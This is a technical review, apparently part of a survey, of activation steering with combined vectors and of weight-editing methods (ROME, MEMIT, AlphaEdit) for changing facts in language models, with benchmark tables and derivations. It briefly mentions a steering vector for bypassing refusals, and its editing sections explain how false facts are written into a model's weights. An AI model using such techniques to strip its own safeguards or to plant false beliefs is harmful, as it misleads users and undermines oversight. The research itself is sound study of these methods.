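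Steering also worked better when the two kinds of activation were well separated along v, relative to their spread. For a trait that was hard to steer, the two kinds overlapped heavily along v, but a trained linear classifier found another direction that separated them almost completely.

For some traits, one vector works for nearly every prompt. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) compared fixed vectors with steering that depends on the input, using a score that combines success with relevance. Averaged over nine models, fixed vectors scored 94.7% for steering into German and 95.1% for Spanish. Input-dependent steering raised these scores only slightly, to 97.1% and 97.9%. Simply asking for the language in the prompt scored 96.6% and 99.1%.

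### The same methods on more models

A method that works on many prompts in one model may still fail in another. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods try to replace the examples in a prompt with a vector. One adds a function vector to an activation from a prompt without examples. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts that contain examples. The other method uses activation patching to copy in a whole activation from a prompt with five examples. The copied activation is called a task vector, but it is unrelated to the weight differences in task arithmetic, which have the same name.

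Da Silva and colleagues used eleven tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation, and compared each result with the same model's accuracy when given five examples. The table shows what percentage of model-task combinations exceeded various fractions of that accuracy.

| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
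| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
| Copied activation, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

The search for the best settings covered every layer, strengths from 0.5 to 64 and up to 1,024 attention heads, so a poor choice of strength can't explain most of the failures. Taking the best score over so many settings also makes the method look better than it is. For capital cities in Mistral-7B, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, about a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. This contradicts the assumption that only a few heads encode the task.

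The remaining method, DoLa, adds no vector. It favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, on the assumption that factual knowledge emerges gradually. It raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, in two of ten models, from 26% to 32% in the original Llama 7B and from 23% to 26% in Pythia 6.9B. Accuracy stayed the same or fell in the other eight. Da Silva and colleagues found that right and wrong answers start to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to distinguish them. They found no clear pattern in the models' architectures that might explain why results varied so much.

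### Predicting which vectors will work

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a check that researchers can run before steering. The check applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to activations from an earlier layer (the logit lens) and counts how often the right answer gets the highest logit.

Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers and a consistent question format. In five models, a concept's highest logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering it. In Llama-8B, steering towards a continent raised the target answer's probability by 77 percentage points, and that concept's accuracy peaked at about 0.7. For concepts about odd and even numbers, where accuracy stayed below 0.05, steering typically changed the probability by less than one point.

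The check also explains why steering at the middle layer, a common default, can fail. In Gemma-2-2B, logit-lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 of 26 for arithmetic, geography and three other kinds of question. A small nonlinear network could recover most of the answers at that layer, but steering there had little or no effect. For arithmetic, steering at the recommended late layer raised probability by 0.84 per unit of change on unrelated prompts, compared with 0.09 at the middle layer.

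The prediction probably works best for single-word answers. Near the end of the network, a steering vector acts almost directly on the logits, and the logit lens measures this direct effect. Billa's test on refusal succeeded at a middle layer. When Billa compared concepts with different question formats, the correlation with steerability was 0.18 and not statistically significant.

*Look Before You Steer* instead examines how closely other directions surround a steering vector. For features from sparse autoencoders, it measured the lowest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions lay close to many others tended to need less strength. The rank correlation was −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, −0.29 in the 2B model at the same layer, and −0.27 or weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation disappeared at the deepest layer tested in the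 2B model. The measure could rank features by the strength they needed but could not predict that strength.

The proposed explanation is that pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours. If two unit vectors have a cosine of c, a push of α along one moves the activation by αc along the other. Neighbours that also promote refusal add to the effect, and those that do something else cause side effects, which the study did not measure.

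### Adding vectors that overlap

Overlap matters more when researchers add several vectors on purpose. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5 and researchers add both at strength 1, the sum's projection on each vector is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so each trait receives 50% more than intended. The length of the sum is √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5) = √3, or about 1.73.

The table also shows the equal strengths that would give a projection of exactly 1 on each vector. In *ORBIT*, Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone in Llama-3.2-3B.

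| Cosine | Projection on each | Length of sum | Corrected strength | Corrected length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0.67 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −0.45 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 1.82 | 1.91 |

All of this is linear, so with more vectors you can find the right strengths by solving a set of linear equations whose coefficients are the cosines between the vectors, as long as no vector is a linear combination of the others. The combined vector may have to be long, though. To make a model both concise and expert, it must be nearly twice as long as either vector alone, and longer vectors do more damage.

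Overlap is different from interference, which later layers create through cross terms. Suppose the concise vector alone raises conciseness by 2 points and lowers expertise by 1, while the expert vector alone raises expertise by 2 and lowers conciseness by 1. If the effects are additive, using both will raise each score by 1. Overlap alone would explain that smaller gain, and steering more strongly could make up for it. If each score rises by only 0.2, the missing 0.8 is due to interference. To distinguish overlap from interference, researchers have to measure each vector's separate effect on every trait, including those it is not meant to change.

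Summed steering vectors can look less effective than they need to if each vector keeps the strength chosen for using it alone. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) used summed vectors as a baseline for its own method, all at layer 10 with a multiplier of 3, which it had chosen for how well it worked on single behaviours. For two unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding both at that multiplier would give a projection of 4.5 on each vector, instead of the 3 from adding one alone.

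### Success as the number of vectors grows

Ghasemi and colleagues steered up to three traits at once in three models. They tried every combination of five tones and every combination of five character traits, such as humour and deception. For each combination, they chose the greatest steering strength that kept the text coherent. The table shows the percentage of targeted traits that improved when they summed the vectors.

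| Model | Traits | One vector | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Tone | 95 | 49 | 35 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Character | 93 | 42 | 29 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Tone | 97 | 56 | 40 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Character | 100 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Tone | 93 | 47 | 40 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Character | 97 | 58 | 58 |

Adding vectors hardly changed coherence, which fell from 87.7 to 86.1 out of 100 for tones in Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers had limited the steering strength to protect coherence, so adding vectors reduced control over the output instead.

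Overlap is unlikely to explain the whole decline, because the character vectors were mostly nearly at right angles to each other. Even vectors at right angles must be weakened when combined if coherence limits the length of their sum. Each of K equal vectors can then have only 1/√K of the strength it could have alone, which is 71% for two and 58% for three. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average gain in character scores fell further, to 59% of the single-vector gain with two vectors and 33% with three. Interference could explain the difference, but so could the scoring, because the unsteered model's average score rose from 1.43 in the one-trait test to 1.92 in the three-trait test, although every trait appeared equally often in both.

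Unequal vector lengths add to the problem. At layer 7 of the same model, the longest character vector was 2.8 times as long as the shortest, so it would dominate a plain sum. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that using two vectors at once reduced trait expression by at least 15% with every method tested, and one trait often dominated the other. Giving the vectors equal length made the text more coherent but did not remove the imbalance.

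None of these experiments sums more than five vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of four and five tones in Llama-3.1-8B, and the average scores were 4.64 and 4.58 out of 10. The unsteered model scored about 5 in the tests with two and three tones. If it would also score about 5 here, adding all five vectors made the answers slightly worse on average. Five vectors form ten pairs and twenty form 190, so results for five are weak evidence of how much interference twenty would produce.

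### Ways to reduce the conflict

*SYNC* (2026) describes averaging the vectors, instead of summing them, as a remedy for the large displacements that sums cause. But averaging K vectors is the same as summing them at 1/K of the strength, so with five vectors at right angles, each trait gets a fifth of its intended push.

Another option is to add each vector at a different layer. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) reports that combining vectors works reliably when each is added at its own best layer and strength. In four models, it combined a language vector with one for conciseness or for bypassing refusals. These traits are largely independent, since an answer can be short in any language. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* found that adding vectors at separate layers could strengthen both traits so much that the text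 became incoherent. Choosing the right layers is apparently not enough unless the strengths are suitable and the traits are compatible.

*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) trains its vectors to be nearly at right angles to each other and uses gates to apply only the relevant vectors to each input. Right angles remove the overlap between vectors but not the cross terms from later layers. When Ghasemi and colleagues tested this method on pairs of character traits in Llama-3.1-8B, coherence stayed at 97.8, but the average score rose only from 1.42 to 1.51. Plain sums of vectors reached an average score of 2.04, with a coherence of 92.1.

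Ghasemi and colleagues' own method, ORBIT, rotates activations within the space that the trait directions span, and skips tokens whose activations already point in the desired direction. It scored 3.08 in the same test, with a coherence of 94.6. Across all the settings in the table above, it improved 53% to 81% of targeted traits when steering two traits at once, and 39% to 72% when steering three. On most of six short benchmarks, accuracy stayed within three points of the unsteered model's. ORBIT acts at every layer while the summed vectors act at only a few, so rotation may not fully explain its advantage.

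### Reading steering vectors out of fine-tuned weights

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, start from fine-tuned weights instead of pairs of texts. They train one LoRA weight change, or adapter, for each behaviour. They then multiply the adapters by strengths s₁ to sₙ and add them all to the model's weights. For a given input x, the activation at a layer is

h(x, s) = h(x, 0) + s₁u₁(x) + … + sₙuₙ(x) + r(s)

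Here uₖ(x) is the slope of the activation with respect to the strength of adapter k. It is a vector in activation space, so researchers can use it for steering without changing the weights. Because uₖ(x) depends on the input, Kunda and colleagues average it over many prompts to get one fixed vector per behaviour, then add the vectors.

The method therefore makes both of the assumptions discussed above, and Kunda and colleagues derive an error bound for each. For a single input, Taylor's theorem limits what the sum leaves out:

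‖r(s)‖ ≤ ½ C ‖s‖²

C is the sum, over the coordinates of the activation, of the largest size that each coordinate's Hessian with respect to s reaches between 0 and s. This Hessian includes the cross terms between adapters. If all strengths are 1 and all the Hessian's entries are equally large, the bound grows with n², so it is nine times as large for three behaviours as for one.

The error from averaging over prompts has a separate limit. The average squared difference between a prompt's own vectors and the fixed ones is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two activations in the sample and Q is the highest rate at which the vectors change with the activation.

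Both bounds concern how closely the steered model matches the model with merged adapters. If the merged model fails to combine two behaviours, a steered model that matches it exactly will also fail.

To reduce the errors, Kunda and colleagues also developed HeRD-Merging, which adds a correction to the weights for each combination of behaviours. The correction for behaviours 1 and 2, for example, has strength s₁s₂. Steering then uses an extra vector for each active combination instead of only adding the separate effects. The method needs four corrections for three behaviours and would need 1,013 for ten.

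The tests used three styles (elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic language) in all eight on-off combinations. Classifiers measured how often each requested style appeared. With vectors at a single layer, plain addition averaged 42.6% over three models, and HeRD-Merging averaged 46.4%. The best existing steering method reached 30.3%, and summed contrastive vectors reached 27.4%.

The next table compares HeRD-Merging's merged weights with steering vectors derived from HeRD adapters, and with the best existing steering method for each model.

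| Model | Merged weights | Vectors at all layers | Vectors at one layer | Best existing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 92.4% | 81.2% | 64.7% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.9% | 35.4% | 42.5% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 34.3% | 32.0% | 31.3% |

Most of the average advantage over existing methods comes from Qwen. In the other two models, the vectors at one layer did only slightly better than the best alternative.

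The merged weights and the vectors at all layers come from the same adapters, so the gap between their scores shows how much the approximation loses. The gap is 11 points in Qwen but 43 in Mistral and 34 in Gemma. The loss could come from curvature, from averaging over prompts or from both, and the scores don't distinguish these causes. The scores also combine the results for one, two and three styles, which hides any decline as the number of vectors grows, and they don't penalise unrequested styles.

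## How fact editing uses a linear model of one layer

Steering with a fixed vector shifts activations on every input, whereas a fact edit should change only the answer to one question. Suppose a researcher wants a model to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". Locate-then-edit methods look for a layer that matters for recalling this kind of fact, then change one of its weight matrices so that the layer gives a different output for the Space Needle.

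*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) searched GPT-2 XL for layers that store facts. The researchers added noise to the subject's name, which made the right answer less likely, then restored activations to their original values to see which ones made the answer more likely again. At the last token of the name, restoring MLP outputs in the middle layers raised the answer's probability by up to 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), therefore changes an MLP in a middle layer. However, an edit there may work whether or not that layer stores the fact.

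An MLP in these models applies an input matrix and then a nonlinear function to the residual stream, producing a long vector k called the key (unrelated to the keys in attention). The output matrix W turns k into Wk, which the MLP adds to the residual stream. Locate-then-edit methods change only W and treat it as a lookup table in which each key retrieves a value.

### Finding an output that gives the new answer

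ROME first computes a key for the Space Needle by placing 50 short random texts before the name, one at a time, and averaging k at the name's last token.

ROME then looks for an MLP output that would make the model answer "Paris". It keeps all the weights fixed and adjusts the MLP's output at the last token of the name directly, using gradient descent to make "Paris" more likely. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes a landmark. The resulting output is the target v, and the edit has to produce the shift r = v − Wk.

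The penalty matters because a transformer processes text from left to right. The key at "Needle" is the same whether the rest of the question is about where the tower is or when it opened. An edit therefore shifts the layer's output for every question that begins with the name, and the target has to change one answer without changing the others.

### Solving for the weight change

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts with a method called MEMIT. In each layer that it edits, MEMIT chooses the weight change ΔW that minimises

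λ × average of ‖ΔWk‖² + Σⱼ ‖(W + ΔW)kⱼ − vⱼ‖²

The preservation term, on the left, penalises changes to the layer's output on keys k sampled from ordinary text. The memorisation term, on the right, penalises any gap between the output for an edited key kⱼ and its target vⱼ. The weight λ on the preservation term is typically 15,000.

To solve this, let the columns of K be the edited keys and the columns of V their targets. Then R = V − WK contains the shifts that the edits need. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over the sampled keys. The derivative of the objective with respect to ΔW is zero when

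λΔWC + (ΔWK − R)Kᵀ = 0

Collecting the terms in ΔW gives ΔW(λC + KKᵀ) = RKᵀ, so

ΔW = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

Researchers don't have to know which facts W already stores. The formula needs only C, which they can estimate by running the model on a sample of text.

For a single edit, the formula moves the output by

r × q / (λ + q), where q = kᵀC⁻¹k

This always falls short of r. ROME instead requires the full shift, and its solution is what the MEMIT formula approaches as λ shrinks to zero:

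ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / q

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) accordingly treats the two methods as versions of one objective, with memorisation as a strict requirement in ROME and a squared penalty in MEMIT. The average of q over the sampled keys equals the number of coordinates in a key, which is 16,384 in GPT-J. With λ = 15,000, a single MEMIT edit to a key with that value of q moves the output only 52% of the way to its target. When there are few edits, ROME's edits hold up better than MEMIT's when the prompt is rephrased, and Meng and colleagues suggest the strict requirement is why.

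### Which parts are linear

Because a single layer is exactly linear in its weights when the key stays fixed, the formula gives the true minimum of the objective.

The target comes from gradient descent through all the later layers, which are nonlinear, so moving the output 52% of the way to the target may not produce 52% of the rise in the new answer's probability that reaching the target would. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports evidence that ROME and MEMIT edits work by diverting attention in later layers from the old fact, which would leave that fact in the model.

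Gradient descent can also raise the probability of a new fact more than necessary. In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) found that facts Llama-3-8B had already learned had an average probability of 0.49. After edits with a version of ROME that handles many facts at once, the new facts had an average probability of 0.99. Stopping gradient descent as soon as the new answer was the most likely one in every training context lowered this to 0.61.

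The edit also preserves the layer's other outputs only approximately. The objective limits the average change in one layer's output over a sample of keys, but not the change for any single key. It also does not measure how much a small change in that output affects the model's answers.

Editing several layers adds another source of error, because changing one layer alters the input to the layers above and therefore their keys. In GPT-J, MEMIT spreads each edit over layers 3 to 8. It finds one target at layer 8, then assigns a sixth of the required shift to layer 3, a fifth of what remains to layer 4, and so on. After changing each layer, it recomputes the edited facts' keys for the next one.

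Giving layer 3 a share of the shift found at layer 8 also assumes that the layers in between pass it along roughly unchanged. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, tested each layer's share separately in three models. The last layer's share raised the new answer's probability by nearly 1, but the earliest layer's share raised it by less than 0.1. When they instead computed a separate target for each layer, the probability rose by nearly 1 at every layer.

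This test is harsh on MEMIT, since the earliest layer supplies only a fifth or a sixth of the shift and isn't meant to change the answer alone. Better evidence is that the earlier the layer, the less closely the shared target matches the direction of the separately computed one. Li and colleagues edited only the first and last of these layers, each with its own target, and improved editing results by an average of 36%. Some of that gain may come from editing fewer layers.

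In some models, even the step from W to the residual stream is nonlinear. Gemma 2 normalises the MLP's output before adding it to the stream, so the stream does not move by ΔWk. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) suggests this is why AlphaEdit, a later method built on the same linear model, did badly on Gemma-2-2B. After 2,000 edits, the new answer was more likely than the old one in 45% of cases, compared with 99.8% in Qwen2.5-3B.

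### Spillover onto other keys

The exact linearity of W has a drawback, because a change made for one key also affects every key that overlaps with it. Suppose keys have only two coordinates and C is the identity matrix. A ROME edit that shifts the output for the key (1, 0) by r is then

ΔW = r × (1, 0)

For an unrelated key (0.6, 0.8), the output moves by (0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0)r = 0.6r, so the unrelated fact receives 60% of the shift meant for another subject. This spillover comes from a single edit, so it is not interference, which requires at least two changes.

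Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derive the general rule. A ROME edit that shifts the output for key kₑ by r shifts the output for another key k by pr, where

p = kₑᵀC⁻¹k / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

This number p is the key overlap. Because p depends on C, the preservation term can reduce spillover onto common keys, but only by increasing it on other keys. In the example below, 90% of the sampled keys are (0.6, 0.8) and the other 10% are (0.8, −0.6). The table compares the spillover from an edit to the key (1, 0) when ROME uses the identity matrix in place of C and when it uses the C of this sample.

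| Other key | Share of sample | Spillover with identity matrix | Spillover with sample's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 90% | 0.60r | 0.10r |
| (0.8, −0.6) | 10% | 0.80r | 1.18r |

The average squared change, which the objective is designed to reduce, falls by more than half. But the output for the rare key now moves further than the output for the edited fact.

In eleven real models, Hu and colleagues found that the overlaps between 128 facts clustered around zero, more tightly in larger models, with a few very large exceptions. In the first layer of four GPT models, the overlap between Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky was above 0.95, and in GPT-J it was 1.00. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00 in GPT-J.

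These pairs end in the same characters, which suggests an explanation. GPT-J's first MLP processes each token before attention has added information from other tokens, so two names that end in the same token have the same key there. Editing methods usually change later layers, where the key reflects more of the name. But if two keys are identical in any layer, no change to that layer's W can give them different outputs.

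### How spillover adds up

After n edits, the output for an unrelated key has moved by

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ

Suppose each shift has length 1 and each overlap has size 0.05. If the signs are random, the n terms largely cancel and their total is typically about 0.05√n. If all the terms have the same sign, the total is 0.05n.

| Number of edits | Random signs | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
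| 20 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 400 | 1 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 500 |

A total spillover of 1 is as large as the shift that gives an edited fact its new answer. Spillover reaches that size after 400 edits in one case and after 20 in the other.

Hu and colleagues conclude that spillover grows linearly with the number of edits. But they also find that overlaps average about zero, which suggests slower growth, with the square root of the number of edits, unless the edits have something in common. For example, edits that move many landmarks to Paris probably need similar shifts, and their keys may all overlap with another landmark's key in the same way.

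*Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) analyses this for pairs of edits. When two weight changes have a positive inner product, they reinforce each other and disturb unrelated facts more. For two ROME edits a and b with C equal to the identity and keys of length 1, the inner product is

(rₐ·r_b)(kₐ·k_b)

It is zero if either the shifts or the keys are at right angles to each other. Editors can't freely choose a subject's key, but they have some choice of target, so the paper proposes choosing targets whose shifts overlap less.

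Solving for several facts together also avoids spillover among those facts. Adding two separate ROME edits for the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) moves the output for (1, 0) by r₁ + 0.6r₂ instead of the intended r₁. The joint formula accounts for the overlap between keys through KKᵀ and, when λ is small, moves each output by almost exactly the intended amount. It protects facts outside the batch only through C.

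### How researchers test edits

Most studies use the same few tests. In the Space Needle example, they measure the following.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Efficacy | How often "Paris" is more likely than "Seattle" after the edited prompt |
| Paraphrase | How often the same is true when the prompt has different wording |
| Neighbourhood | How often "Seattle" is still more likely than "Paris" for other subjects in Seattle |
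| Downstream performance | Results on general tasks such as MMLU, judging grammar or classifying sentiment |

The efficacy test checks whether the model has memorised the edit, and the neighbourhood test checks whether the edit spills over to other subjects. Paraphrase success depends on some useful spillover, because different words before the name produce a slightly different key, and the edit must still work for that key. The neighbourhood test does not cover other facts about the Space Needle, although they share its key.

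The first three tests compare only two answers, so a model that chose between them at random would score about 50% on each. After 10,000 ROME edits, GPT-J scored 50.2% for efficacy, 50.4% for paraphrase and 50.2% for neighbourhood. Half of the edits therefore counted as successes even though the model had apparently stopped distinguishing the answers. Some studies instead require the new answer to be the most likely of all tokens, so their scores are not comparable with these.

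The measured damage from an edit also depends on which unrelated facts are tested. Meng and colleagues edited single facts in GPT-2 XL with ROME and with fine-tuning. On zsRE, a question-answering dataset that tests randomly chosen unrelated facts, accuracy on those facts was 24.2% before editing, 24.2% after ROME and 23.2% after fine-tuning. They then built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements with neighbourhood prompts about similar subjects. The neighbourhood score fell from 78.1% to 75.4% with ROME and to 40.4% with fine-tuning. The damage was mostly to facts about similar subjects, which zsRE rarely tests.

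These probability comparisons don't measure whether the model can still write fluently, so studies often add a fluency score, which falls when text repeats the same word sequences. Fine-tuning GPT-J on 10,000 facts achieved 99.4% efficacy but lowered its fluency score from 622 to 294.

### Projecting edits away from known keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to eliminate spillover onto existing knowledge instead of penalising it. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys that an edit should leave alone. AlphaEdit builds a projection matrix P that removes every direction these keys use, so that PK₀ = 0. If the weight change has the form ΔP for some matrix Δ, then

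(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The layer's output on those keys stays the same however large the edit is. The directions that remain form the null space of K₀.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose (0.6, 0.8) is the only key to protect. The edit for (1, 0) becomes r × (1, −0.75). It still shifts the output for (1, 0) by r, and the output for (0.6, 0.8) moves by (0.6 − 0.6)r = 0. But protecting that key makes the weight change 25% larger and moves the output for (0.8, −0.6) by 1.25r instead of 0.8r. If (0.8, −0.6) also needed protection, any nonzero edit would change the output for at least one protected key.

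The full AlphaEdit formula is

ΔW = RKᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + KKᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits, which later edits should not disturb. The identity matrix I comes from a penalty on the size of the weight change.

In practice, K₀ comes from 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia, and these use every direction at least slightly, so the true null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit therefore treats a direction as unused if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ is below a small threshold such as 0.01. The guarantee then no longer holds exactly, even for the sampled keys. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how much the layer's output on those keys changed across 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. The change grew steadily and was often larger than with MEMIT.

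AlphaEdit nevertheless scored much better than MEMIT after 2,000 CounterFact edits to the same model, as Fang and colleagues report.

| Model | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the AlphaEdit scores to within about one point, but found that performance had broken down by 5,000 edits. Even at 2,000 edits, the neighbourhood score is 22 points below the unedited model's, so substantial spillover remains.

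The projection may not explain AlphaEdit's advantage. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold in Llama-3-8B, so P is almost the identity matrix. Switching the projection off hardly changed efficacy, paraphrase or neighbourhood scores, while changing the strength of the size penalty changed all three greatly. Making the projection remove more directions raised neighbourhood scores but sharply lowered efficacy and paraphrase scores, because the edits needed some of those directions too. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) likewise reports that, for individual facts, projection weakens an edit most when the edited key lies in heavily used directions.

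AlphaEdit cannot fully protect a key that lies partly in directions the threshold counts as unused. Facts unlike anything in the Wikipedia sample are the most likely to have such keys. The method also computes P only once, from the unedited model. Editing layer 4 changes the keys that the same text produces in layer 5, so they may no longer lie in the directions that P removes.

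## What happens as edits accumulate

A model in use needs repeated corrections. Sequential editing writes each batch of facts into weights already changed by earlier batches. The editor computes keys and targets on this edited model, so damage from early edits can change later edits as well as add to the damage they cause.

In *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli reported that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT first lost earlier edits and general abilities slowly, then lost nearly everything at once. Later methods withstand more edits, but some still fail in the same way.

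In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) tested AlphaEdit on Llama-3.1-8B with questions from zsRE. The overall score combines success on the edited questions, success on paraphrases and the share of answers to unrelated questions that stayed the same.

| Edits | Unrelated answers preserved | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
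| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Success on the edited questions was still 97% after 1,000 edits, so someone who checked only that score would have missed the damage. The overall score of a newer method, UltraEdit, fell gradually from 0.82 after 100 edits to 0.67 after 10,000, when only 42% of unrelated answers were preserved.

As with steered text that becomes incoherent, a gradual change inside the model can cause a sudden drop in accuracy. Suppose the right answers to unrelated questions lead their closest rivals by 5 logits on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and every edit reduces every lead by 0.002. Accuracy is then 99.9% after 1,000 edits, 84% after 2,000 and 16% after 3,000, although the damage has grown linearly.

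### Why studies disagree about the breaking point

In *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, Singh (2026) applied ROME edits in sequence to GPT-2 XL. By the 25th edit, the scores for retaining edits and for preserving unrelated facts had both fallen to zero. The same happened in GPT-J, but MEMIT kept both scores at 100% at every recorded checkpoint when tested on that model. Singh therefore attributes the collapse to ROME rather than to weight editing in general.

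MEMIT did much worse in *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), which edited models to correct their wrong answers to medical exam questions. The table shows accuracy on two unrelated tests, TriviaQA (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

| Model | Test | Unedited | MEMIT, 50 edits | MEMIT, 100 edits | AlphaEdit, 100 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | TriviaQA | 33.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.6 |
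| Llama-3.2-3B | GSM8K | 64.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TriviaQA | 51.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 77.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 32.4 | 27.7 | 21.8 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GSM8K | 81.9 | 65.9 | 1.1 | 83.6 |

After 50 MEMIT edits, the Llama models wrote unreadable text such as random punctuation. Qwen lasted longer, so part of the disagreement comes from the choice of model. Fang and colleagues saw similar differences with ROME. After 100 edits, Qwen2.5-7B still gave 51% of the edited answers, compared with 17% for Llama-3-8B and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. A model with 32 billion parameters gave only 2%, so larger size evidently does not protect a model.

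Batch size probably matters even more. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied MEMIT to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, and performance held for the first 1,000 edits. That is 20 times as many edits as ruined the closely related Llama-3.1-8B in the medical test, but the weights changed only ten times. Editing facts in a batch also avoids spillover among them and takes all their targets from the same version of the model.

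ROME failed within 25 edits. EMMET, the version of ROME that handles many facts at once, keeps ROME's strict requirement but still had 85% efficacy after 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 in Gupta and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B. The requirement alone therefore can't explain ROME's failure.

Each of these comparisons changes more than one thing. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment that used ordinary fine-tuning to teach Llama-3-8B 1,000 zsRE facts. One version trained the model on each fact until it had learned it, then moved on. The other cycled through all the facts several times. Both processed one fact at a time with the same settings. The table shows success at the end of training for each fifth of the facts, in the order the first version learned them.

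| Training order | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact after another | 51% | 71% | 76% | 86% | 96% |
| Cycling through all facts | 99% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The facts and the model were the same, so later training must have overwritten the earlier facts. When Yang and colleagues then increased the batch size, the model also kept more of its general abilities. The closed-form methods may respond differently, but they also never revisit earlier facts.

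Some tests can miss a collapse. After 50 MEMIT edits, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.5% on TruthfulQA, up from 49.7% before editing, although it could no longer write a readable answer. Scores also depend on what counts as a successful edit. On CounterFact, Gupta and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more likely than the old one, and AlphaEdit scored 73% after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025) required the new answer to be the most likely of all, and AlphaEdit scored 4% after 15,000 edits.

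The result also depends on the dataset. Under the same strict rule, AlphaEdit scored 87% on zsRE after 15,000 edits. Many zsRE edits probably need smaller changes than CounterFact edits, because the unedited model already scored 35% on zsRE but less than 1% on CounterFact, whose statements are all false.

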